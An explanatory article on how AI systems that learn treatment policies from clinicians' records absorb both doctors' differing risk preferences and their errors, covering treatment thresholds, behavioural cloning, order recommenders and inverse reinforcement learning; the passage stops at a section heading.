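# Learning treatment policies from clinicians who differ in both preference and error

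## Why doctors treat similar patients differently

Health researchers use the term "practice variation" for differences in how clinicians treat patients whose recorded conditions are similar. Some of this variation arises because doctors weigh harms differently. For example, one doctor may consider a missed heart attack far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, while another considers it only somewhat worse. Some of it arises because doctors misjudge their patients. An AI system trained on doctors' recorded decisions will learn both their priorities and their mistakes, and the records have no labels to separate the two.

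*Attributing practice variation by its sources*, a study of varicose vein treatment in the Netherlands, dates research on variation in medical practice to 1937, when J. Alison Glover found differences in tonsillectomy rates among British schoolchildren that he could not explain. *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973) then reported wide differences in the use of care between neighbouring communities in Vermont, and took them as a sign of widespread uncertainty about what worked. More recently, a 2015 Australian government report found a 6.5-fold difference in children's tonsillectomy rates between areas, according to *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy*.

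Differences in treatment between regions may partly reflect differences between their patients. *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) instead compared doctors within the same emergency department, using 2.1 million visits to 105 departments in the US Veterans Affairs health system. It adjusted for the time of the visit, the room, the patient's age and sex, and the triage urgency score. Among patients with chest pain, a doctor at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6% to hospital and a doctor at the 90th percentile admitted 56.6%. Patients' prior illnesses were not correlated with their doctor's admission rate. Patients of high-admitting doctors were no less likely to die in the following month or year, though admission may have benefits that mortality does not measure.

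Which doctor a patient saw explained only 9.3% of the variation in chest pain admissions, but that was about twice as much as the urgency score explained. Coussens and Ly suggest that doctors who admit fewer patients may be better at telling serious cases from harmless ones, may be more comfortable with uncertainty, or may need a higher risk before they act. Some doctors may also find it harder to arrange follow-up outside the hospital. The data could not separate these possibilities.

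### Judging the risk and weighing the harms

Separating preference from error requires a model of the decision. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) divides the decision into two steps. The doctor first judges how likely the patient is to have the disease. Diagnostic skill, which is how accurately the doctor ranks patients by their true risk, belongs to this step. The doctor then decides whether the estimated risk is high enough to act on, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

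The second step requires a trade-off weight, which is how many times worse someone holds one harm to be than another. Here, the weight *k* is how many times worse it is to miss a case than to treat a patient who did not need it. A smaller *k* means a greater risk tolerance, which is a clinician's willingness to leave a possible disease untested or untreated.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. An unnecessary treatment counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed case as *k* units, and a correct decision as 0. The value of *k* determines the treatment threshold, which is the value of *p* above which treating is better than not treating.

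- Treating does harm only if the patient is healthy, so its expected harm is 1 − *p*.
- Not treating does harm only if the patient is sick, so its expected harm is *kp*.
- Treating is better when 1 − *p* < *kp*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

A doctor who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad (*k* = 1) should treat above a threshold of 50%. The threshold drops to 10% at *k* = 9 and to 1% at *k* = 99.

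The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this threshold in 1975. Their paper *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the idea to cases where a test is available, with one threshold for when to start testing and another for when to treat without a test. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with *k* equal to *B*/*H*.

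The formula assumes that no further test is available, and that the probability of disease and the harms are independent of each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the second assumption fails when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent. For example, someone who has had a blood clot already has the condition, and what remains uncertain is whether a clot will return. For such cases they set the probability of disease to 1 and derive a threshold for the event instead. Treatment is warranted when the untreated risk exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. This threshold still depends on how the harms are weighted. If a blood thinner seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of recurrences, the threshold is 2.5% for a patient who minds both harms equally, and 5% for one who minds the drug's harm twice as much as another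 clot.

Doctors also do not reliably follow the threshold model. Its calculated thresholds have tended to look implausible compared with the ones doctors use, and Djulbegovic and colleagues give this as one reason few clinicians have adopted it. The model is best read as describing what a consistent doctor would do.

### Three doctors and one patient

Take a patient whose findings, read correctly, imply a 20% risk of disease. Three doctors see this patient, or three patients exactly alike.

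| Doctor | Trade-off weight (*k*) | Treatment threshold | Risk as the doctor judges it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 12.5% | 20% | Treats |
| B | 3 | 25% | 20% | Does not treat |
| C | 7 | 12.5% | 8% | Does not treat |

B and C leave identical records, with the same findings and no treatment. B's choice was right by B's own weight (*k* = 3), since not treating has an expected harm of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and treating has one of 0.8. With C's weight of *k* = 7, not treating has an expected harm of 1.4, which is higher than the 0.8 for treating, so C would have treated the patient if C had read the findings correctly.

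Only C made an error, meaning a choice that is worse by the decision-maker's own trade-off weight, given the information available at the time. Someone may well think that B's weight of 3 is too low for this disease, but that is a disagreement with B's values, and the weight could be too low even if B read every chart perfectly. Whether a choice was an error also doesn't depend on what happens to the patient afterwards. Four out of five such patients turn out to be healthy, and in those cases C will seem to have chosen well and A to have overtreated.

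### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the standard way to show the pattern that the two steps produce over many patients. The vertical axis gives the true positive rate, here the share of sick patients whom the doctor treats. The horizontal axis gives the false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom the doctor treats. A doctor who treats nobody is in the bottom left corner, and one who treats everybody is in the top right. Lowering the threshold moves the doctor along the curve from bottom left to top right. If the doctor ranks patients no better than chance, the curve is a straight diagonal. The better the ranking, the more the curve bows towards the top left, where the doctor treats all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones.

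A doctor's skill determines which curve they are on, and their preference determines the point on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 patients are sick, and that doctors A and B are equally skilled and so share a curve. At one point on it, a doctor treats 180 of the sick and 240 of the healthy. At another, a doctor treats 150 of the sick and 96 of the healthy. If A considers a missed case 7 times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment (*k* = 7), the first point causes 20 × 7 + 240 = 380 units of harm and the second causes 446, so A should prefer the first. If B uses *k* = 3, the totals are 300 and 246, so B should prefer the second. A third, less skilled doctor treats 150 of the sick and 240 of the healthy. This doctor misses as many cases as B and overtreats as many people as A, so no value of *k* makes this result better than A's or B's.

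The best point can also be found from the slope of the curve, which equals (1 − *S*)/(*kS*) at that point, where *S* is the share of patients who are sick. In the example, the slope is about 0.57 for A and 1.33 for B. A larger *k* gives a smaller slope, and ROC curves get flatter as they rise, so the doctor with the larger *k* should operate at a higher point on the curve.

Skill also affects where on the curve a doctor should be. When a miss is much worse than an unnecessary treatment, a radiologist who reads X-rays less accurately may do well to diagnose more patients. Two radiologists with the same *k* can therefore have different diagnosis rates. Chan and colleagues studied pneumonia diagnoses in the Veterans Affairs system, where moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The radiologists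 who diagnosed more cases also missed more. If they had shared one curve and differed only in *k*, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. A high treatment rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a doctor is cautious.

### Noise and bias

C's misreading may have been noise, or random error. For example, C might have been tired, and would have put the same patient at 20% the next morning. It could also have been bias, which is error that leans the same way each time and that many doctors may share. Perhaps C trained somewhere that taught everyone to underrate this disease, in which case C's colleagues make the same mistake.

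The psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses "noise" more broadly. In an interview for WBUR's *Cutting through the noise to explore human judgement* (2021), he defined it as "unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical" and gave the example of three physicians judging one case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, include both doctors who disagree with each other and a doctor who decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. By that definition, the disagreement between A and B could also count as noise, since the patient's treatment depends on which doctor is on duty. Here "noise" means only random error in judging the case, because the broader definition does not separate preference from error.

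Averaging doctors' estimates reduces random error but not a bias they all share. If a hundred doctors' estimates scatter randomly around a true risk of 20%, their average will be close to 20%. If all hundred estimate the risk 12 points too low, their average will be 8%, and adding a thousand doctors with the same bias won't change it. Chan and colleagues simulated pooling the readings of two radiologists and found that it closed 35% of the gap between present results and perfect diagnosis. They treat this as an upper bound because the simulation assumed independent errors, and radiologists who work in the same place may make some of the same errors.

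The most awkward kind of bias concerns the treatment itself. Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, gave American doctors written cases and found that they held very different views on how to treat the same patient, often at odds with professional guidelines. A doctor might have a *k* of 3 if she knew how little good a drug does, but believe it does twice as much. She then acts as if *k* were 6, with a threshold of about 14%, and treats our 20% patient just as A does. Her estimate of the risk is correct, but her choice was still an error if the evidence on the drug was available to her.

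In practice, "preference" often means whatever is left after accounting for skill. Chan and colleagues say their own preference estimates also reflect outside incentives and doctors' wrong beliefs about their own skill. Their plain-language summary, *The role of diagnostic skill*, published by Microeconomic Insights, adds individual biases.

### Reasons that are neither preference nor error

Hidden information, meaning what the clinician knew but the record does not contain, is probably the hardest of these to handle. Suppose C's 8% came from seeing how easily the patient climbed onto the couch, which C correctly took as a good sign but never wrote down. The record is the same as it would be if C's 8% were a misreading, but C was right. *Pediatric Emergency Care Variation* notes that researchers usually attribute variation to doctors' preferences or quirks, although the large datasets behind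 such studies capture only some of the factors involved. Cutler and colleagues similarly note that even detailed clinical data contain only part of what a doctor knows about a patient's health, and almost nothing about the patient's other reasons for wanting or refusing care.

Those reasons are themselves a source of variation. B may have used a weight of 3 because the patient, told of the risks, preferred to wait. Researchers don't normally count this as a fault. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* reserves the term "unwarranted variation" for differences that patients' needs and preferences don't explain. Cutler and colleagues found that patients' preferences explained little of the difference in spending between American regions. But individual preferences largely cancel out in a regional average, so they could still explain many individual decisions.

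Local resources also change what a sensible doctor does. A doctor who can get a patient seen in clinic tomorrow risks less by sending them home tonight. *Considering the full care pathway in regional variation in paediatric otitis media*, a paper on children's ear infections, cites Norwegian research that found that general practitioners' workload, access to a hospital and the availability of ear, nose and throat specialists affected referrals.

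A fee for a procedure, or fear of a lawsuit over a missed case, can push a doctor to treat at a lower level of risk for reasons unrelated to harm to the patient. In the records, this looks just like a larger *k*. The evidence that these incentives explain much of the variation is mixed. Few of the doctors whom Cutler and colleagues surveyed reported recent decisions made purely for money. Many said they had intervened out of concern about malpractice claims, but their answers did not explain why some doctors recommended more treatment than others. These findings rest on doctors' own accounts of their motives, so some caution seems wise.

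### AI that learns from these decisions

Several kinds of clinical AI learn from clinicians' decisions. Some recommend drug doses or fluids in intensive care after training on records of past stays. Others predict which patients need a test or a hospital bed, and their training label is often what a doctor ordered. Image-reading systems frequently take their labels from radiologists' reports. Language models that draft treatment plans also learn this way when developers tune them on answers that doctors wrote or preferred.

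A system that recommends treatment contains a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every patient state. The state is the information the system has about the patient, such as age, test results and treatment so far. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded decisions. Trained on the records of A, B and C, a policy would treat this patient with a probability of one third, which reflects both B's values and C's mistake.

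Other methods use a reward function, a numerical score for states, actions or outcomes that the policy should maximise. Reversing the sign of the harms used to derive the threshold gives a reward function with scores of 0 for a correct decision, −1 for an unnecessary treatment and −*k* for a missed case. With *k* = 7, the best policy treats everyone whose risk is above 12.5%, and with *k* = 3 it leaves our patient untreated. Developers can write the reward function themselves or use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer it from the doctors' decisions.

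## Copying what clinicians do

Much of imitation learning's appeal is that it needs no reward function, so nobody has to decide how many unnecessary treatments are worth one missed case before training starts. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, studied children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Formal knowledge of how best to run the machine is incomplete, the records contain no reward signal, and experiments on such sick children would be unethical. But the records covered nearly 17,000 hours of specialists running the machine.

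A copied policy should also stay within accepted practice. If no doctor gives a certain drug to patients with kidney failure, a policy trained on their decisions will very rarely recommend it, while a policy that maximises a badly written reward function might. Copying can also pick up tacit knowledge, the skill that doctors use but could not write down as rules, if it leaves some trace in the record. When the records come from many doctors, their random errors should cancel. Psychologists were testing a version of this last claim more than fifty years ago.

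### A model of the judge against the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. He fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, without giving it the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated.

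A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while the regression applies the same weights every time. Goldberg used an equation that separates this effect from the others:

accuracy of the judge = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + a remainder

Here *Rₑ* is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, *Rₛ* is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings, and *G* is how closely the two weighted sums agree. The remainder is whatever the judge gets right that no weighted sum captures. The model's accuracy is *G* × *Rₑ*, or 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31 for the typical psychologist. Inconsistency (*Rₛ* = 0.77) lowered the psychologist's own accuracy to 0.24, and the remainder raised it to about 0.28. Any tacit knowledge too subtle for a weighted sum would be in that remainder, so the model was more accurate than the psychologist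 here even without it.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, at 0.35, and modelling that average did not improve it. The best single psychologist reached 0.39, but Goldberg saw no reliable way to identify the best judge without knowing the diagnoses.

It is less clear that such models capture expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared models of judges with models whose weights were random except for their sign. Across five studies, the random weights did about as well, and equal weights did better. When students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Models of these judges reached 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining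 it. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. A system trained to copy the overall ratings would not have learned to predict survival.

The evidence from medicine is also mixed. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 52 judgment tasks and found that models of judges beat the judges by an average of 0.07 in correlation. For the 14 medical tasks, the average gain was 0.00. Correcting for measurement error and similar flaws raised the gain to 0.35 on the ten medical tasks with enough data. This is weak evidence that the models do better in medicine, because the result depends so heavily on the correction.

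### How behavioural cloning works

Behavioural cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. It treats copying as an ordinary prediction problem. The developer turns the records into pairs, each with a patient state *s* and the action *a* that the clinician took, and chooses a model, often a neural network, that gives a probability π(*a* | *s*) for every action in every state. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

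loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

The sum runs over all *N* recorded decisions. A decision adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, so training raises the probability of whatever clinicians did. Because the loss treats every recorded action as correct, it also trains the system to imitate mistakes, as *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out for robots that learn from people.

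Suppose clinicians treated a share *q* of the patients in one state, and the model gives treatment a probability of *p*. The average loss for these patients is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Setting its derivative to zero gives *p* = *q*, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the learned probability is just the share of such patients whom clinicians treated. That share is an average over clinicians:

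π(treat | *s*) = Σ *wⱼ*(*s*) × πⱼ(treat | *s*)

Here πⱼ is clinician *j*'s policy and *wⱼ*(*s*) is the share of patients in state *s* whom clinician *j* saw. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for experts who each label an equal share of the data.

The weights can change the policy's majority action. For example, if seven of ten doctors always treat a certain kind of patient, three never do, and each has seen 100 such patients, the policy treats with a probability of 70%. If the three who never treat have instead seen 300 each, the probability falls to 700/1,600, or 44%, and the majority action becomes not treating. Doctors who see more patients get more influence by default, whether or not they are more careful.

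Averaging can also take a cloned policy outside accepted practice. When the action is a number, such as a dose, developers often have the model predict a bell curve around a central value. *ABC* (Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) shows that cloning then settles on the mean of the experts' actions. If half the doctors give 5 mg and half give 15 mg, the policy centres on 10 mg, which none of them uses. The paper's alternative training method settles on one of the experts' common actions instead, though the tests used toy problems and a simulated hopping robot.

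### When 70% of doctors treat

If the cloned policy gives treatment a probability of 70% for a set of findings, the developer still has to turn that number into a decision. The developer could have the policy always take the majority action, so that every patient with those findings is treated, or have it sample, so that each has a 70% chance of treatment.

Many systems have a temperature setting that moves between the two. A common form raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the split stays at 70/30. At *T* = 0.5 it becomes about 84/16, and at *T* = 0.1 the policy treats almost everyone.

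Whether the majority action is a good idea depends on why the doctors disagreed. The table gives the expected harm per patient for three possible reasons, where an unnecessary treatment counts as 1 and a missed case as *k*.

| Why doctors split 70/30 | True risk | Weight used to judge | Always treat (majority) | Sample 70/30 | Never treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 20% | *k* = 7 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
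| Different risk tolerance | 20% | *k* = 7 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Different risk tolerance | 20% | *k* = 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Bias shared by most | 8% | *k* = 7 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

With independent noise, every doctor has a *k* of 7 and would treat after reading the findings correctly, but each has a 30% chance of misreading them. The majority action is then right every time, while each doctor is right 70% of the time. Goldberg found this gain, which can make a copy more accurate than every doctor it copied.

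Zhang and colleagues showed this in chess. They trained models on online games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. At a temperature near zero, the first two models played at a rating of around 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not exceed 1,500, probably because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sampling from the plain average can never beat the best expert. But all chess players want to win, so when two of them choose different moves in the same position, at least one has usually chosen a worse move, whereas doctors can disagree without either being wrong.

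This happens when doctors differ in risk tolerance. All the doctors correctly see a 20% risk, but 70% of them share doctor A's *k* of 7 and 30% share doctor B's *k* of 3. If doctors differ only in their thresholds, always taking the majority action applies the median doctor's threshold (weighted by caseload) to everyone. All these patients are therefore treated, although 30% of the doctors would not treat them. By the minority's weight, each patient is 0.2 units worse off than without treatment, but someone looking at the policy would see only that it is very consistent.

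When most doctors share a bias, the majority action can be the worst choice. Suppose the findings imply a true risk of 8% and every doctor has a *k* of 7, so none should treat. But 70% of them trained where everyone reads these findings as a 20% risk, so they treat. Copying the majority overrules the 30% who were right. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that a model of several judges will keep any misconception they share. Newer methods for noisy data have the same problem. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that more than half of the demonstrations come from the expert policy, and describes this as a typical assumption in the field.

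Sampling avoids imposing one side's view, and does less harm than the majority action when most doctors share a bias. But it treats a random 70% of these patients, which no doctor in the example does on principle, and it may give different answers if asked twice about the same patient. Whether one of these patients gets treatment already depends on which doctor is on duty, but that doctor can at least explain the decision.

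All three situations produce the same 70%, so the training data cannot tell a developer which rule to use.

### Systems that predict orders

Hospital order recommenders list the tests, drugs and procedures that doctors usually order for similar patients, and mostly leave the final choice to the doctor. In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on the records of 57,624 patients at Stanford's hospital to predict which of 1,639 possible orders a patient would receive within 24 hours. They trained it on records from before 2011 and tested it on later ones.

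Wang and colleagues compared ClinicNet with order sets, which are fixed lists that hospital committees write for situations such as an admission for pneumonia. About 32% of ClinicNet's suggestions matched what doctors ordered, compared with 15% for the order sets. Both included just under half of the actual orders. Wang and colleagues add that such predictions may be unsuitable where past ordering was incorrect, and they see a continuing role for lists that people write deliberately.

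Weighting the training loss can introduce a trade-off into a system that supposedly has no objective, as it did in ClinicNet. Most possible orders are absent for most patients, so Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for orders that did occur by a constant, *w*, which they chose by testing which settings predicted best. This changes the learned probability from *q* to *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*), which passes 50% when *q* is above 1/(1 + *w*). That is the treatment threshold formula with *w* in place of *k*. If *w* were 3, an order that only 30% of doctors place would get a score of 56%. Wang and colleagues set ClinicNet's cut-off separately, to match the order sets on the share of orders caught, but this is also a choice about how many unneeded suggestions to accept for each missed order.

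Predicting clinicians' orders more accurately does not necessarily lead to better orders. *OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 43 physicians worked through five simulated cases, some with a recommender of this kind and some without. The physicians used its suggestions in nearly every case where it was available, but a panel of clinicians rated their orders as about equally appropriate with and without it. This result does not show whether training a recommender only on better clinicians would help.

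Other researchers copy decisions to understand them. In *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to turn a patient's history into a small, readable formula for the next decision. They tested it on antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 intensive care patients and on brain scan orders for patients with Alzheimer's disease. They measured how well it predicted the doctors' decisions using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.82 for antibiotics and 0.72 for scans, close to the best opaque neural networks (0.84 and 0.72).

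The formulas for antibiotics fell into groups that depended mainly on whether the patient had received antibiotics at the previous step. Patients tended to stay on antibiotics if they had received them at that step and to stay off them otherwise. Finishing a course is often sensible, but this pattern means that a high score comes partly from repeating the last decision. If that decision was a mistake, the policy will tend to continue it.

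A developer may have to infer clinicians' actions before learning to predict them. In the ECMO study, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues had records of 78 children but no log of what the clinicians did. They inferred actions from hourly changes in four quantities, counting a change as an intervention if it passed a limit set by physicians. Three of the four (oxygen and carbon dioxide in the arteries, and oxygen saturation) are measurements of the child, so a sudden deterioration could count as a clinician's decision. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables, was the best of three learning methods at predicting the inferred actions for children it had not trained on, and its confidence was the most realistic. The researchers present it as a baseline for clinician behaviour, and leave for later work whether departures from it are related to brain injury.

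Newer systems produce more complete orders. *CAREAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads a patient's record and writes a set of orders, including the dose, frequency and duration of each drug and a reason for giving it.

### Models of whole medical histories

Since 2025, some of the largest models trained on health records have copied doctors almost incidentally. They learn to predict the next event in a patient's history, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. That event might be a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a doctor's order.

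*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of generative models trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. To make a prediction, Comet generates many possible futures for a patient and counts how often an event occurs in them. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models trained separately for each task. Its predictions of the drugs, tests and procedures in a single visit were also better than a list of the patient's past ones.

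Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, warn that these models score higher when a test doesn't separate new events from repeated ones. Repeat prescriptions are easy to predict, and predicting them is little evidence that a model can choose a first one. RAVEN, a model described in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), therefore gives repeated events less weight in training. It uses the records of about 1.29 million patients in New York. The model in *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) takes a patient's history and a question about the patient, and estimates the answer directly instead of simulating futures. It beat a Comet-style model on two of three datasets and roughly matched it on the third.

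Comet's predictions of disease may also depend on doctors' decisions. For most of the diagnoses in one test, it flagged more than a quarter of the patients weeks before the diagnosis appeared in their records. Waxler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it detected the disease before the doctors did or relied on tests that the doctors were already ordering.

There is some reason to suspect the latter. *Behind the paper*, researchers' summary of their own study in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes models trained on billing data from nearly 43 million hospital stays. Apart from basic details about patients and providers, the data contained only what clinicians did and used, with no test results. The models performed nearly as well as published ones that used the full record, with an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital. A doctor who suspects a heart attack, for example, orders a troponin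 test, so the order alone predicts the diagnosis. A model that relies on such orders can be very accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

### Inversion problems

Accuracy figures for order recommenders measure how well a system predicts what clinicians will do, but its users hope for good judgment. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, call this gap an inversion problem. The goal is a mental state, such as an expert's considered opinion, which has to be inferred from behaviour because the data do not contain it.

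One of their examples is a system that reads X-rays after training on radiologists' diagnoses. It predicts what a radiologist would say about an image, which may differ from what the same radiologist would conclude when rested and careful. They cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. They knew of no system that allowed for fatigue, and the training data typically do not include how long the radiologist had been working. Training on more data of the same kind would only make the system better at predicting radiologists' diagnoses, including the errors they make when tired.

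Kleinberg and colleagues concede that they have less direct evidence of harm from automating experts than from social media feeds. Their one medical case is knee pain, where clinicians are more likely to overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. An algorithm trained on the clinicians' assessments will tend to do the same.

Defenders of imitation can partly answer this objection. If fatigue scatters readings in both directions, the error is random, and averaging over many radiologists removes it. If fatigue makes radiologists miss more, a developer who knew how long each had been working could include those hours as an input to the model, then have it predict the reading at hour one. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves suggest collecting a small, expensive set of more deliberate judgments, learning how everyday behaviour departs from them, and applying the correction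 to the large dataset. For instance, a hospital could ask rested radiologists to reread a few thousand images without time pressure. An imperfect correction could still be useful, though it would miss any bias that the rereaders share.

But this reply works only if careful clinicians would agree. Rested doctors with a *k* of 7 would still disagree with those with a *k* of 3 about treating a patient with a 20% risk, and more rereading would not produce a single expert judgment for the system to copy.

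## Inferring what clinicians are trying to achieve

Doctors' actions vary with fatigue, workload and the information they have, while their goals change much more slowly. A radiologist who misses more fractures at the end of a shift, for example, still wants to find them. This difference is the main argument for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which estimates the reward function that best explains clinicians' decisions and then trains a policy to maximise it.

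A system that recovers the doctors' goal could achieve it better than they did. Suppose we infer through IRL that a group of doctors use a trade-off weight of *k* = 7. A system with more accurate risk estimates could apply that weight more consistently than they do, including in situations they never faced. If a new blood test shows that a patient's risk is 5% rather than the 20% it appeared to be, a weight of 7 implies that treatment is not worthwhile. A policy that copies past decisions has no records with the new test to learn from.

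People can also inspect an inferred goal. *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) suggests using such goals to audit treatment policies and to find out which institutions treat a disease more aggressively.

The same decisions can fit many goals. For example, a reward function that scores every outcome as zero makes every decision equally good, so it is consistent with any set of records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. To narrow down the goals, an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method has to assume something about how doctors choose and how they go wrong.

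### Maximum-entropy IRL

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008 and used it to model drivers' routes. It assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, meaning the total reward that the action can be expected to bring:

P(action) = e^(*α* × value of the action) / (the same expression summed over all available actions)

The number *α* measures consistency. At *α* = 0 the doctor chooses at random, and as *α* grows the doctor chooses the best action more reliably.

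The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions would reproduce the averages a developer wants to match in the records, such as length of stay. The exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Bayesian IRL uses a similar rule, but it gives a probability for each possible reward function rather than finding only the best-fitting one.

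For the treatment decision, the value of treating is −(1 − *p*) and the value of not treating is −*kp*, where *p* is the risk of disease. The rule then gives:

log odds of treating = *α* × [(1 + *k*)*p* − 1]

Doctors are equally likely to treat or not treat at *p* = 1/(1 + *k*), the treatment threshold. In effect, the method finds the risk at which doctors treat half of their patients and works out *k* from it. It then gets *α* from how sharply the treatment rate rises around that risk.

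The rule assumes that doctors rarely make very harmful mistakes. With *k* = 7 and *α* = 5, a doctor makes the wrong choice for 27% of patients at 10% risk, where a mistake adds 0.2 units of expected harm. At 20% risk, a mistake adds 0.6 units, and the error rate falls to 5%. At 40%, it adds 2.2 units, and the doctor makes the wrong choice about once in 60,000 cases. The rule also assumes that mistakes are unsystematic, so a wrong choice for one patient does not make the same mistake more likely for the next.

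Real records can easily break the first assumption. Suppose a patient with a 90% risk refuses treatment and nobody writes down why. With the same *k* and *α*, the rule gives this decision a probability of about 3 in 100 trillion. Only a lower *α* or a different *k* can make the decision more probable, and lowering *α* makes the doctors seem much less consistent than they are.

### What the rule infers about Doctor C

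Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem. Doctor C has a *k* of 7 but reads a 20% risk as 8%, so does not treat. Under maximum-entropy IRL, the log odds of treating at a true risk of 20% are *α* × (0.2*k* − 0.8), which is negative only when *k* is below 4. If C leaves most such patients untreated, the method will therefore estimate C's *k* as below 4.

Suppose Doctor C has the same values as Doctor A, and so the same treatment threshold of 12.5%, but judges every risk at 40% of its true size. C then treats only when the true risk is above 31.25%, because 40% of 31.25% is 12.5%. That threshold corresponds to a *k* of 2.2, so C would seem more tolerant of risk than Doctor B, whose *k* really is 3. More records of the same kind would increase the method's confidence in this wrong answer.

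A system that maximised this inferred reward would leave patients at 20% risk untreated, which is the wrong choice under C's real weight. Even perfect risk estimates would not correct this, because IRL has built C's mistake into the reward.

If C instead misjudged patients' risk at random, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, C would still treat about half of the patients at 12.5% risk, and the method would recover a *k* close to 7 with a lower *α*. The method could also recover the right weight if C had written down the 8% estimate, because the developer could then use that estimate instead of the true risk.

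### Very different weights that fit equally well

Even if doctors are unbiased, their records may not be enough to determine what they are trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (2019) used Bayesian IRL to study when doctors take intensive care patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. The seven weights in its reward function covered abnormal or unstable vital signs, hours on the ventilator, and whether the patient could breathe unaided after the tube came out.

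Yu and colleagues, who ran the study, compared the policy based on the inferred weights with one that gave all seven weights the same value. The inferred weights were very different from equal ones, but the two policies agreed with doctors' decisions at similar rates. Riachi and colleagues report that the policy with inferred weights agreed with doctors' ventilator decisions 99.6% of the time, and the one with equal weights 99.7%. For sedative doses, the figures were 54.2% and 53.5%.

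Riachi and colleagues suggest this happened because the objectives were correlated. Removing the tube too early upsets the patient's vital signs and can lead to more hours on the ventilator, so a policy that avoids one of these problems tends to avoid all three. The records did rule out some goals, because policies with randomly chosen weights agreed with doctors much less often. But close agreement with doctors was poor evidence that the method had found the right weights.

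### The composite-outcome method

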